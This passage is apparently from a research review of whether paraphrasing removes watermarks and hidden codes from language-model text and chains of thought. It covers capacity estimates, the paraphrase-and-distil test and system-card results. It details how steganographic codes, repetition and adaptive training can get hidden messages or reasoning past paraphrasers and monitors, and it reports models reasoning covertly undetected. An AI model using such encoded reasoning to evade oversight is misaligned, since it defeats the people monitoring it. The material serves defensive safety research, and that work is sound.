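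Paraphrasing can disrupt meaning-based watermarks partly because a numerical representation only approximates meaning. Even a faithful paraphrase can move a sentence across the border of a region. It can also change the units a scheme depends on. *SAMark* (2026) points out that reordering sentences can disrupt watermarks that treat each sentence as a unit. Meaning-based schemes do not always outperform other schemes. The one in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) was competitive at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% it generally did worse than the strongest alternatives, especially under aggressive paraphrasing.

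Signals that rely on specific content should be harder to remove. Krishna and colleagues proposed that a developer keep every text its model writes and search this archive for similar meanings. With 15 million stored texts, the search caught between 80% and 97% of the paraphrases. It relies on the content that the paraphraser has to preserve instead of a watermark. *SemTrace* ties each bit of a mark to one of two factual statements, and its detector checks which of them the text implies. A paraphraser that keeps the facts also keeps the bits, which is the floor described in the previous section.

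### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without making the text noticeably worse, while a weak watermark resists only certain kinds of change.

The first condition is that the rewriter can tell whether a new text answers the prompt at least as well as the old one. The second is that the rewriter can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and can eventually lead from any good answer to any other. These changes must also not run in a fixed cycle.

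The rewriter starts with the watermarked text, whose quality is q, and makes a random change, such as replacing a few words. The rewriter keeps the change if the quality is still at least q, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Repeating this produces a random walk among texts of quality q or better.

After enough steps, such a walk forgets where it began. The probability of ending at any particular text approaches a fixed value that depends on the kind of changes and on the quality standard, but not on the watermark's key. The detector has to leave nearly all texts written without the key alone, because otherwise it would accuse innocent writers. If its false-alarm rate is at most ε_pos, and the walk is within ε_dist of its limit, the final text escapes detection with a probability of at least

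(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)

The general theorem guarantees only about half of this, because it assumes the rewriter can move freely only among texts of at least median quality. With a false-alarm rate of one in ten, the rewriter succeeds about 45% of the time. If it can also move freely among lower-quality texts, the success rate can approach 90%. The number of changes the rewriter has to try grows with the length of the walk and with the share of changes that fail the quality check.

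The same argument covers a hidden message of any length. If the final text hardly depends on the starting text, it can reveal hardly anything about a message in the starting text. The walk retains only q, the quality it had to match, and a defender could remove even that by using the same quality standard for every text. So the theorem that shows the limits of watermarking also supports paraphrasing as a way to destroy hidden messages.

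A rewriter used to remove a watermark, however, does not have to preserve the meaning. Zhang and colleagues observe that someone who wants an essay without a watermark can use a different essay that would get the same grade. But a reader who relies on a model's report or reasoning usually needs that particular content. If the rewriter also rejects every change that alters the meaning, the walk removes the original wording but preserves the content.

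Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three watermarks in news texts of about 200 tokens. A small model replaced short passages, and another model, with help from GPT-3.5, judged the quality. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's watermark, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 rated the rewritten texts only slightly worse than the originals, at −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The quality check was essential, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version in all 40 cases when the small model wrote texts on its own.

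This is encouraging for a defender with a weak but trusted model, since checking quality may be easier than writing well. But the experiment showed only that the watermark score fell below the usual detection threshold. The rewritten texts still averaged above zero, the expected score for unmarked text, so they probably kept some trace of the originals. Zhang and colleagues expect longer walks to do better. Nobody has measured how long a walk through real text must be before no decoder could recover any information about the original.

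Removing a signal may also make the text less useful. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can be copied by training another one on its answers in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. Before training, they paraphrased the answers or translated them into French and back to weaken a signal that would identify the copy. They found that weakening the signal can also make the copy less capable and less faithful to the original.

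### Signals with a proof

Other researchers have proved that some hidden signals survive rewriting when there are limits on what the rewriter may do. Because of those limits, the proofs don't contradict the theorem.

Schemes that protect against bounded edits need enough of the original wording to remain. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), the token watermark of 2023 needs a sufficiently long stretch that is close to what the model wrote. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn hide bits with pseudorandom error-correcting codes. These codes add redundancy, so the receiver can recover the message unless the damage exceeds what the code can correct. The encoded message looks random to anyone without the key.

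Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, define two kinds of robustness. In the weaker kind, the rewriter must leave at least a given share of all short runs of words intact. In the stronger kind, the rewriter may change any wording but must keep the text's numerical representation within a distance δ of the original's. Both guarantee that a rewriter with realistic computing power who stays within these limits has only a negligible chance of making the decoder fail.

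Neither condition is quite the same as preserving the meaning. Inserting "not" leaves most runs of words intact but reverses a sentence's meaning. Perry and colleagues consider the stronger definition closer to what a warden would do, because people protest when wardens garble their letters. The guarantee doesn't cover a defender who is willing to alter the text by more than δ.

Both schemes carried three-bit messages in the tests. The scheme for bounded edits recovered every message when the rewriter shuffled up to 20% of the text within sentences, and about 90% of messages when the shuffling ran across the whole text. It withstood paraphrasing of up to 5% of the text, but recovery fell quickly beyond that. The meaning-based scheme recovered every message even when a model paraphrased half of the passages.

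The second result is strong but rests on only 20 texts. Even with no failures in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The paraphraser also rewrote at most half of the passages and did not try to move them further than usual from their original meaning.

A larger test measured how often a single hidden bit stayed the same when a model paraphrased the passage carrying it. With the better version of the scheme, the bit stayed the same in 91.6% of 1,000 alternative replies to the same opening and in 83.8% of 1,000 longer messages from one continuous conversation. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, these rates correspond to capacities of about 0.58 and 0.36 bits per passage. The proof requires similar texts to give the same bit almost always, and ordinary paraphrases did not fully meet that requirement. The scheme compensates with error correction,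 which requires more text.

### One bit or many

Most of the detection results above concern only whether the text carries a watermark. A multi-bit watermark must also carry a recoverable message, such as the identity of the user who requested the text. Paraphrasing damages the message much more than it damages detection.

A calculation shows why. Suppose a text has 300 tokens, and each still indicates the correct bit value 60% of the time after paraphrasing. If all of them encode one bit, the majority is right in about 99.98% of texts. If they are divided among 32 bits, each bit gets about nine tokens and is right only 73% of the time, so all 32 are right in about one text in 20,000. Better codes would help, but at the capacity calculated earlier for this error rate, 0.029 bits per choice, no code could reliably send more than about 9 bits in this text.

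Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorMark*, measured detection and message recovery for 36-bit messages hidden in 400 tokens. Before paraphrasing, the best version of their scheme detected every watermarked text at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 98.9% of the hidden bits were correct. After paraphrasing, it still detected 58% of the texts, with an AUC of 0.93, but only 54% of the bits were correct, where guessing would give 50%. The decoder can detect the watermark if any message scores higher than chance would allow, but it can recover the hidden message only if the right one scores highest.

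If paraphrasing flipped each bit independently, getting 54% of the bits correct means that about 0.2 of the 36 bits got through. An older scheme in the same test, which distorts the text more, had 62% of its bits correct, or about 1.6 bits per text by the same calculation. Both figures are close to the result of Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 experiments, in which codes usually got fewer than two bits per answer past a paraphraser.

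A newer paraphraser, GPT-5-mini, left even less of the hidden message. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) put 32 bits into texts of 250 to 350 tokens using seven schemes, including MirrorMark and a new one of their own, all set to change the text as little as possible. Changing 10% of the words made complete messages almost impossible to recover. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the texts, the share of correct bits was between 49.8% and 50.9% for every scheme. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that robust multi-bit watermarking at these lengths, with so little distortion, was still an open problem.

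Results since then have been mixed. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports more accurate decoding than competing methods when 24 bits are hidden in 200 tokens, but accuracy falls as DIPPER changes and reorders more words. *HiMark* (October 2026) reports higher accuracy and robustness to paraphrasing.

Small leaks add up if a sender can spread one message over many texts. At 50.9% accuracy, a text with 32 hidden bits conveys less than a hundredth of a bit of information, so 100,000 tokens would carry two or three bits. At the 54% that Jiang and colleagues measured, the same amount of text would carry about 50 bits, enough for a password or a short instruction.

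These estimates apply to signals in the choice of tokens. A sender who encodes the message in meaning can do much better, as Perry and colleagues showed with three-bit messages. At 0.36 bits per passage, an ideal code could deliver a 32-bit message in about 90 passages, even if a model paraphrased every one.

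## Can paraphrasing reveal whether today's models hide reasoning?

People deliberately planted almost all the hidden signals described so far, but paraphrasing can also help show whether a model has developed its own. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rewording a model's reasoning hardly affected its answers, but that model wrote only a few sentences of reasoning. Developers use reinforcement learning to train newer models to write much longer chains of thought, and this training could favour any code that helps produce correct answers.

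### The paraphrase-and-distil test

In 2025 Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 study of paraphrasing, published a four-step test that Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4.6.

1. Collect the model's written reasoning on problems that it solved correctly.
2. Have another model paraphrase all of it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Train one to imitate the original reasoning and the other to imitate the paraphrases.
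4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy.

Researchers call this kind of imitation "distillation". In the last step, each copy writes all of its own reasoning and its answer, with no paraphrasing. If the original reasoning contained a useful code, the first copy could have learned to write and read it. The second copy was trained only on paraphrased text, which should no longer contain the code, so it should do worse than the first.

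Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while the model is still working would be more direct. Roger tried this briefly and found that the interruptions seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. A drop after paraphrasing could therefore happen just because the text looked unfamiliar. Distillation avoids this problem because each copy works in the style it was trained on.

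### An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger took 10,000 samples of correct mathematical reasoning from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. The instructions imposed a standard style, and the paraphraser chose its words partly at random. Both precautions help destroy hidden codes. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when an equation comes next and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swapped the two kinds of list, the code would survive, because a copy of the model could learn the reversed rule. Always using bullets would destroy the code, as would choosing the kind of list at random.

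In the published samples, the paraphraser standardised much of the wording. Where the original model paused in various ways to check or reconsider its work, the paraphrases often say "This is wrong. Let's try something different." In one case, the paraphraser also changed the meaning by writing "This is wrong" after a correct calculation that the original model had only proposed to double-check.

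On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in this version's performance on these problems. Weaker base models trained on the same material did much worse overall, but paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference for them either.

Accuracy was slightly lower when the paraphraser received the reasoning in separate chunks. These paraphrases had a less consistent style, which may have made them harder to imitate. But a commenter on the post thought that paraphrasing in chunks was more likely to disrupt a hidden code, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

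Roger also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. A model can benefit from writing more words because it performs more computation, even if the words are meaningless. Roger therefore trained one copy to answer without any reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of written reasoning.

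In another control, Roger deleted random words from the reasoning before training a smaller base model on it. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for original and paraphrased reasoning, though it might have fallen more for the originals if they had contained a fragile code. Roger considered this evidence ambiguous because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text anyway.

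### How much could a small gap hide?

A paraphraser may destroy only part of a code, so the benefit of hidden reasoning can be larger than the gap between the two copies. In the comments on the post, Roger proposed a way to limit how much larger. Let E be the number of percentage points that encoded reasoning adds to the model's accuracy, and r the share of this benefit that paraphrasing destroys. The gap between the copies is then

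G = r · E, so E = G / r

Roger read the paraphrases and would have been very surprised if they had broken less than a fifth of the link between wording and content. If r is at least 0.2, the hidden benefit is at most five times the gap. Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so hidden reasoning could account for at most about a seventh of the benefit. Roger added that a gap of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning, because the same calculation would allow a hidden benefit of 25 points.

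The weakest part of this argument is the value of r, which Roger judged by eye. In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, a paraphraser with similar instructions left four of the six planted signals almost intact. If the text's meaning carries the signal, r can be zero, and the gap then sets no limit.

The formula also relies on the benefit shrinking in proportion to the damage, which isn't true of a code that repeats itself. Suppose a paraphraser reverses one hidden bit in ten. A bit written once is then right 90% of the time, so it has lost a fifth of its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time. This is the loss Roger assumed. If the model writes each bit three times and uses the majority, it is right 97% of the time and the loss is only about 6%. The hidden benefit could then be about 18 times the gap. However, ordinary training does little to reward repetition when nothing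 disturbs the code, so this objection matters mainly for models whose training includes a paraphraser.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Roger tested each copy on 1,500 samples and estimated a standard error of about 1 point for each accuracy figure. If the errors were independent, a measured gap of 1.4 points could reflect a true gap of up to about 4.2, which would raise the limit from 7 points to 21. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since all the copies answered the same questions.

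### The test in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic repeated Roger's test on Claude Opus 4.5, then again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Each time, the two copies performed very similarly.

| Model tested | Paraphraser | Samples of reasoning | Problems used to compare the copies |
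|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11,000 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11,000 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9,000 | Anthropic's internal mathematics test |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the paraphraser's instructions because the earlier paraphraser had more often repeated large chunks of the original. A code can survive in any passage the paraphraser copies, so the later tests are stronger and the earlier clean results are somewhat less reassuring.

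The reasoning came from an unfinished version of Opus 4.6, because the test takes a lot of computation. Anthropic expected similar results from the final version, arguing that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, if at all, and that most of the reinforcement learning was already done. This is plausible for a code that develops slowly, but Schulz and colleagues showed that a model can learn to disguise its reasoning very quickly if the task leaves it enough free choice.

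AIME 2025 is also a small test. It has 30 problems, and Anthropic sampled 16 answers to each, or 480 per copy. If each copy got 80% of them right and the answers were independent, the difference between the copies' scores would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, which is as large as the gap Roger would have found very concerning. The uncertainty may be smaller because both copies attempt the same problems, but "very similar" on this test is weaker evidence than on MATH.

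Anthropic concluded that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning on mathematics tasks is "likely human-understandable", having written "very likely" for Opus 4.5. This conclusion goes further than the test, which shows at most that the model did not need whatever the paraphraser removed. A code carried by the choice of method would remain in the paraphrases, and a person could read every sentence without noticing it.

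In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic described another limit. Even if a model does not write in code, it may leave out things a monitor would want to know, and paraphrasing cannot reveal reasoning that the model did not write down.

Anthropic's later cards give the subject less prominence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists no section on encoded content. Neither do the 2026 cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic may still run the test. The June card does have a section on how easily people can monitor the model's chain of thought, including how well the model can control what it writes there. Anthropic says Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contains more jargon, which gives a paraphrase test more to examine.

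Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other leading developer had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. Yet some of the oddest reasoning comes from those developers' models. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 with word choices so strange that they could not tell whether it was harmless or an attempt at a code. Odd wording alone is weak evidence of a code, because training can produce it by accident.

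### Why both results are ambiguous

Anwar and colleagues object that both outcomes of the test are ambiguous. If there is no gap, the paraphraser may have failed to remove the code, or the copies may never have learned it. The model that wrote the reasoning could have developed its code during long reinforcement learning, whereas the copies have to learn it from about 10,000 examples.

Teaching a model to reason in code can be difficult. In some of Roger and Greenblatt's training runs, GPT-3.5 failed to learn even a simple code accurately. But Anwar and colleagues trained the stronger GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and its advantage over readers who had not learned the cipher grew as the number of examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. About 10,000 examples may therefore be enough for a code that appears in every line. A code that appears only occasionally in otherwise ordinary text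 would be harder to learn.

A gap is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed honest reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, a code, and the paraphrases may be harder to imitate for reasons of style. Roger tried to prevent these problems by asking for common formatting and, in the main experiment, by discarding samples whose length had changed by more than a quarter. The length filter excluded about a tenth of the samples, but it would not remove a paraphrase of similar length that calls a correct calculation wrong.

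Anthropic's comparison is also limited to accuracy in mathematics, so it would miss a hidden message that served some other purpose, such as a note to another model. In a related experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in samples of reasoning but left the numbers readable, and added remarks about being tested to some samples. Readers who couldn't decipher the words predicted the answers almost as well as readers with the original text, but were much worse at spotting the remarks.

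The copies may never learn the code, but comparing the first copy with the original model partly addresses this worry. If the original gained a lot from a code that the first copy failed to learn, the copy should do clearly worse. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported only a small drop, and suggested that it might have arisen because the training examples kept only the final answer outside the reasoning. An unlearned code therefore probably contributed little, unless the copy found another way to reach the same accuracy. In that case, the code would have been useful but not necessary.

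The test can also be informative when combined with others. Anwar and colleagues themselves say it can detect codes that leave no statistical trace in the text, because it measures how the text affects behaviour. A model that checks the reasoning for anything suspicious would miss those codes, but it might notice a signal in the meaning, which paraphrasing would leave in place.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model relies on a code. Suppose also that a test gives a clean result 95% of the time if there is no code and 50% of the time if there is one. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5.5%. A clean result from a second test with the same error rates that misses different codes lowers it to about 3%. If the second test misses the same codes, its clean result barely changes the estimate. Running the same kind of paraphraser on more mathematics problems therefore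 helps less than adding a test with different weaknesses.

### Models that nobody pushed to hide anything

Models may be able to hide reasoning even if they don't normally do it. Anwar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zolkowski and colleagues and others, which found that models of the time could reason in simple codes when told to, but did less well when the text had to be more complex. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) extended such tests to 28 models, from past generations to the strongest then available. It measures how often the models refuse, how accurately they write the code, whether a monitor notices and whether they solve the hidden task. A model needs to succeed at all of these at once, so a high score on one is weak evidence of danger.

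More recent models have more control over what they write. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at carrying out covert tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The 2025 results may therefore no longer show the limits of what models can do, although a model that can control its reasoning can't necessarily hide a code in it.

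The models that passed the paraphrase test had little incentive to use a code. Anthropic reports that no reward or penalty in Opus 4.5's reinforcement learning depended on the content of its reasoning. For Opus 4.6, a technical error let the content affect the reward in fewer than one in 10,000 training episodes. Opus 4.6 also began by imitating the readable reasoning of earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that training inadvertently had some influence on Mythos Preview's reasoning, so that model may have had some incentive to use a code.

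None of the reports describes a model that had to get information past a paraphraser to earn its reward. The results are evidence that ordinary training had not made these models dependent, in mathematics, on codes that paraphrasing would destroy. They are very weak evidence about an adaptive attacker, whose code would have developed because it survived paraphrasing. Neither Roger nor Anthropic reported testing a model with a known code, which would have shown how large a gap to expect when a code is present.

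## How far does the comparison with broken input transformations hold?

Most of the evidence that paraphrasing removes hidden messages comes from tests in which the sender did not adapt to it. The evidence for input transformations had the same weakness before 2018. This is a reason for caution, but the two problems differ in several ways, some of which favour the defender and others the attacker.

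The table compares paraphrasing with input transformations point by point. For images, it uses Athalye and colleagues' rules, under which the attacker knows everything about the defence except the outcome of its random choices.

| | Attack on an image classifier | Hidden message sent past a paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a fixed classifier give a wrong label | Get information to a decoder that is on the sender's side |
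| Constraint on the attacker | The picture may change only by a small, measured amount | The text must stay useful and look ordinary |
| Feedback | The attacker can run the defended system as often as necessary | Plentiful if the paraphraser is part of training, scarce in deployment |
| Randomness | The attacker knows the possible transformations but not the next draw | The same, if the sender knows the paraphraser |
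| Who commits first | The defender | Either side, depending on when developers train the model and the paraphraser |
| Success | The classifier mislabels the picture | Enough bits arrive, perhaps spread over many texts |

### Failed attacks and failed decoders

In both cases, a failed attack proves little. Just as a gradient search can miss a harmful change within the limit, a decoder can miss a message that is still in the text. If M is the message, Y the paraphrase and M̂ the decoder's guess, then

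I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; Y)

A test with one decoder measures the left side, but the defender needs to know the right side, and for every possible code.

*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) shows that hidden messages can survive a transformation that previously made them unreadable, if the networks are trained for it. The researchers trained one neural network to hide a 30-bit message in a small colour picture and another to read it. When nothing disturbed the pictures during training, the reader got only 50% of the bits right after JPEG compression, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers trained both networks with a simulation of JPEG between them, the reader got 85% right after real JPEG compression. If the errors are independent, about 12 bits of information per picture now got through instead of none.

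The year before, Guo and colleagues had proposed JPEG compression and cropping, among other transformations, to protect classifiers. The rounding in JPEG leaves no useful gradient, so both the attacks on classifiers and the methods for hiding messages used smooth approximations of it. *Neural Cover Selection for Image Steganography* (2024) took its approximation, which passes the gradient through unchanged on the backward pass, directly from Athalye and colleagues' attack.

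The networks trained to withstand JPEG compression altered the brightness of the picture much more than those trained without any disturbance, with a squared error almost thirty times as large. Zhu and colleagues still could not tell the altered pictures from the originals by eye.

A similar method works for text. In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) trained a language model to write text that a second model, the detector, could recognise. The two models took turns learning, and the language model was rewarded according to the detector's score. Adding paraphrased texts to the detector's training examples made detection more reliable after paraphrasing, even with DIPPER, a paraphraser not used in that training. The signal conveyed only whether the model had written the text, and the experiments covered only two small language models.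 Still, training produced a signal that resists paraphrasing without anyone having to design it.

### What the honest reader needs

The comparison is weakest on why the image attacks succeeded. They exploited features that the classifier needed, so the defender could not remove those features without making the classifier worse. A paraphrased text has two readers, the honest one and the decoder, who may need different things. The honest reader of a report usually needs its meaning but not its exact wording, so a paraphraser can in principle discard everything that a code in the wording depends on.

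*Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) gives an extreme example, a method that watermarks an existing text by rewording it. If a paraphraser happened to restore the original wording, no detector could find the watermark, yet the reader would lose nothing. An image defence can't remove an attack so harmlessly when the classifier relies on the features under attack. When a text's signal is in its meaning, however, the honest reader and the decoder both need that meaning, so the comparison is close again.

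### Who moves last

Let L(E, P) be the number of hidden bits that a code E gets past a paraphraser P. If the sender commits to a code and the defender responds with the best paraphraser, the leak is the left side of

max over E of min over P of L(E, P) ≤ min over P of max over E of L(E, P)

If the defender commits first and the sender responds, the leak is the right side, which is never smaller.

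Suppose a text has two places where a sender could hide a bit, and the paraphraser can thoroughly rewrite only one of them without damaging the text. If the sender chooses first, the paraphraser rewrites that place and removes the bit, but if the paraphraser chooses first, the sender uses the other place. A paraphraser that chooses at random each time removes the bit in half of cases, unless the sender hides it in both places.

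Roger and Greenblatt assumed the paraphraser would move second, which is realistic if a developer trains it after freezing the finished model. But the defender also has to find out which hidden messages survive paraphrasing. When Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser in this order, they already had a reader that could decode the messages.

Zhou and May measured how much such knowledge helps against signals carried by patterns of reasoning. On a set of science questions, 89–99% of complete messages from three models survived an ordinary paraphraser, but only 20–41% survived one that knew which pattern carried the signal. Despite this large improvement, between 0.05 and 0.16 bits per step of reasoning still got through, if the remaining errors are independent and equally likely in both directions.

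If developers keep the same paraphraser while they train new models, the order reverses and the defence comes before the model. This makes little difference if the new model's training contains no information about the paraphraser, because the model then has nothing to adapt to. But developers often compare several versions of a model and keep the one that works best. If they compare them with the paraphraser in place, they may favour a version whose hidden signals survive it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes a similar effect for systems that monitor a model's reasoning, where developers fix the problems a monitor detects and are left with those it misses.

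The paraphraser clearly moves first if it is part of training. Schulz describes a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo in which one model learns to write the reasoning, a frozen paraphraser rewords it, and another model learns to answer from the paraphrase. The arrangement is meant to discourage codes, but it has the same structure as Zhu and colleagues' system, in which an encoder and a decoder learned together with a fixed disturbance between them. The main difference is that Zhu and colleagues directly rewarded recovering the hidden message, whereas Kokotajlo's proposal rewards good answers, which a model can also reach by reasoning openly.

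Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only in deployment. The model then has no paraphraser to adapt to during training, but it may perform worse in deployment because it has never worked with paraphrased reasoning. If a model trained this way still uses a code, Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying a very different one, in the hope that codes fitted to the first will fail against the second.

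The evidence for that hope is mixed. Xu and colleagues trained a signal that carried over from one paraphraser to another. When Zhou and May replaced the paraphraser in their tests on mathematics, the share of messages recovered fell by 38 percentage points for one model but rose by 29 points for another. Replacing the decoder made much less difference. A new paraphraser can therefore let more messages through than the old one, so a defender has to remeasure how many get through after every change.

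### Training through a random paraphraser

A paraphraser that chooses its words partly at random can reword the same text differently each time. One might expect this to confuse a model in training, just as random resizing was supposed to confuse attackers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text x, the paraphraser turns it into y, and the model receives a reward R(y). Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise

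J(θ) = E[r(x)], where r(x) = E[R(y) | x]

Here r(x) is the average reward for x over all the ways the paraphraser might reword it. Expectation over transformation uses the same kind of average, but of the wrong label's score over random changes to a picture.

The gradient for training is

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) · ∇ log π(x)]

where π(x) is the probability that the model writes x. The paraphraser's own gradient does not appear, so it does not matter that nobody can differentiate a paraphrase. In practice, training compares each reward with the average and makes the texts that did better after paraphrasing more likely.

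For example, suppose a model needs to pass a yes-or-no result to a later stage of its reasoning and cannot state it openly. A delicate code leads to the right answer 95% of the time if it survives paraphrasing, but it survives only one paraphrase in ten. A crude code leads to the right answer 70% of the time and survives eight paraphrases in ten. If the code is lost, the model guesses and is right half of the time. The average accuracies are then

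delicate code: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5%

crude code: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%

Training with a paraphraser favours the crude code over the delicate one, which it would otherwise favour. A single reward is weak evidence of which code is better, but with about 150 texts of each kind, the difference is twice its standard error. Randomness in the paraphraser slows this learning but doesn't prevent it. Schulz reports that Mathew and colleagues found that two models trained against a paraphraser could still communicate secretly if the training pressure was strong enough.

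However, reinforcement learning gives much poorer guidance than a classifier's gradient, which shows how every pixel affects the result. The model gets one number for a whole text, and only for texts it already writes, so training cannot reward the crude code if the model never tries it. Schulz and colleagues explained a code to two models and then rewarded only their final answers. The smaller model did no better than guessing. The other, about eleven times larger, got every answer right by training step 30 and used the code for its hidden reasoning. The experiment involved no paraphraser, and neither model had to invent the code.

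Open reasoning also survives paraphrasing and is easier to learn than a code. A paraphraser will garble any private shorthand it cannot interpret, so paraphrasing during training may push a model towards clearer language. That benefit is less certain if training also penalises what the model writes openly. Skaf and colleagues found that such penalties can change how a model expresses its reasoning without changing the method it uses.

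### Little feedback and a shared code

A deployed model usually has far fewer attempts and less feedback than someone attacking a classifier. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent when they needed to. A deployed model typically writes a text once and never learns how the paraphraser changed it or whether the receiver understood it. Its weights also stay the same between conversations, so it cannot gradually improve a code unless developers train it further on the results.

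The sender also needs a receiver who knows the code, whereas a classifier reacts to an altered picture without any prior agreement. Systems trained separately may not develop the same code. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a detection program with access to the encoder identified altered pictures with 98% accuracy. When it had only five other encoders, trained in the same way from different random starting points, its accuracy fell to 50%. Each encoder had its own pattern, which makes it harder for separately trained systems to decode each other's messages, but also harder for a defender to prepare for one model's code by studying another's.

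The difficulty is much smaller when a model writes to itself or to a copy of itself. Zhou and May's decoders also worked well across different models, but the researchers had told them what to look for.

A defender can keep the paraphraser secret and replace it without retraining the main model. Researchers who test image defences rightly put little trust in secrecy, since the details may leak. But a deployed model has few ways to obtain those details, and replacing a paraphraser may be easy. Secrecy and replacement help mainly against codes that depend on how one particular paraphraser rewrites text.

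### Freedom and repetition

Text has no equivalent of the limit ε on changes to a picture. A model writes the whole text, so it can choose the content, length and order, as long as the result is useful and arouses no suspicion. Roger and Greenblatt had to use a quality score and a suspicion rating in place of a measured limit. A defender who tests only small departures from a typical answer would leave most of these options untested.

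The sender can also repeat a message, much as a watermark repeats its signal. Each paraphrased text might indicate the right answer to a yes-or-no question only 55% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of 1,001 such texts will still be right 99.9% of the time. A paraphraser that leaves a small advantage over guessing in each text can therefore eventually let the whole message through, whereas an image defence that stopped all but a few attacks would count as a great success.

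Repetition takes time, and the receiver has to identify which texts belong together. It therefore works better for copies of a model that exchange many texts than for encoded reasoning, where the model needs each intermediate result before it can finish the task. But a single bit may be enough to signal to another system that it can act.

### Three kinds of attacker

People who design a code for a model have most of the advantages of the attackers who broke the image defences. They can test the code against the paraphraser and revise it until it survives. They can also give the finished code to both sides, and train a model on worked examples so that it does not have to discover the code itself. Schulz and colleagues trained six models this way, without a paraphraser. All six learned to pass on hidden values, and four also learned to reason in disguise on at least one task, which took between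 2.4 and 20 times as much training. Human attackers beat all the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, and that result is most relevant to codes designed by people.

A model can learn to hide information during training without planning to. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of CycleGAN, an image program that learns to convert pictures from one type to another and back. During training, it began to hide information in the converted pictures because this helped it reconstruct the originals. For language models, Schulz lists several ordinary pressures that might reward a code, including penalties for long reasoning. If the paraphraser is part of training, the model can adapt to it thoroughly, and the comparison with expectation over transformation is closest. If the paraphraser is used only in deployment, a code can survive it only by luck or because it is robust for some other reason.

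A model that decides to hide something without any practice has to choose a code, guess what the paraphraser will do and rely on the receiver to make the same choices. Schulz and colleagues tested an easier version in July 2026, again without paraphrasing the text. They described a code to eight leading models, gave two worked examples and switched off the models' usual reasoning. Several combinations of model and code passed on given values accurately without looking suspicious, but almost none could reason covertly on ordinary questions. On a task full of arbitrary choices, one of nine models succeeded. GPT-5.5 got 92% of the hidden answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately.

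Schulz expects that models which deliberately conceal their reasoning will probably start with a private language, because that is easier than disguising their reasoning as ordinary text. A monitor would have a good chance of detecting such a language, and a paraphraser might garble it.

The lack of feedback is a serious handicap for a sender who hides a message in the wording, because the sender has to guess which word choices and phrasings the paraphraser will keep. It matters much less when the message is hidden in the meaning, which the sender can expect any faithful paraphraser to keep.

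## What would a convincing adaptive evaluation measure?

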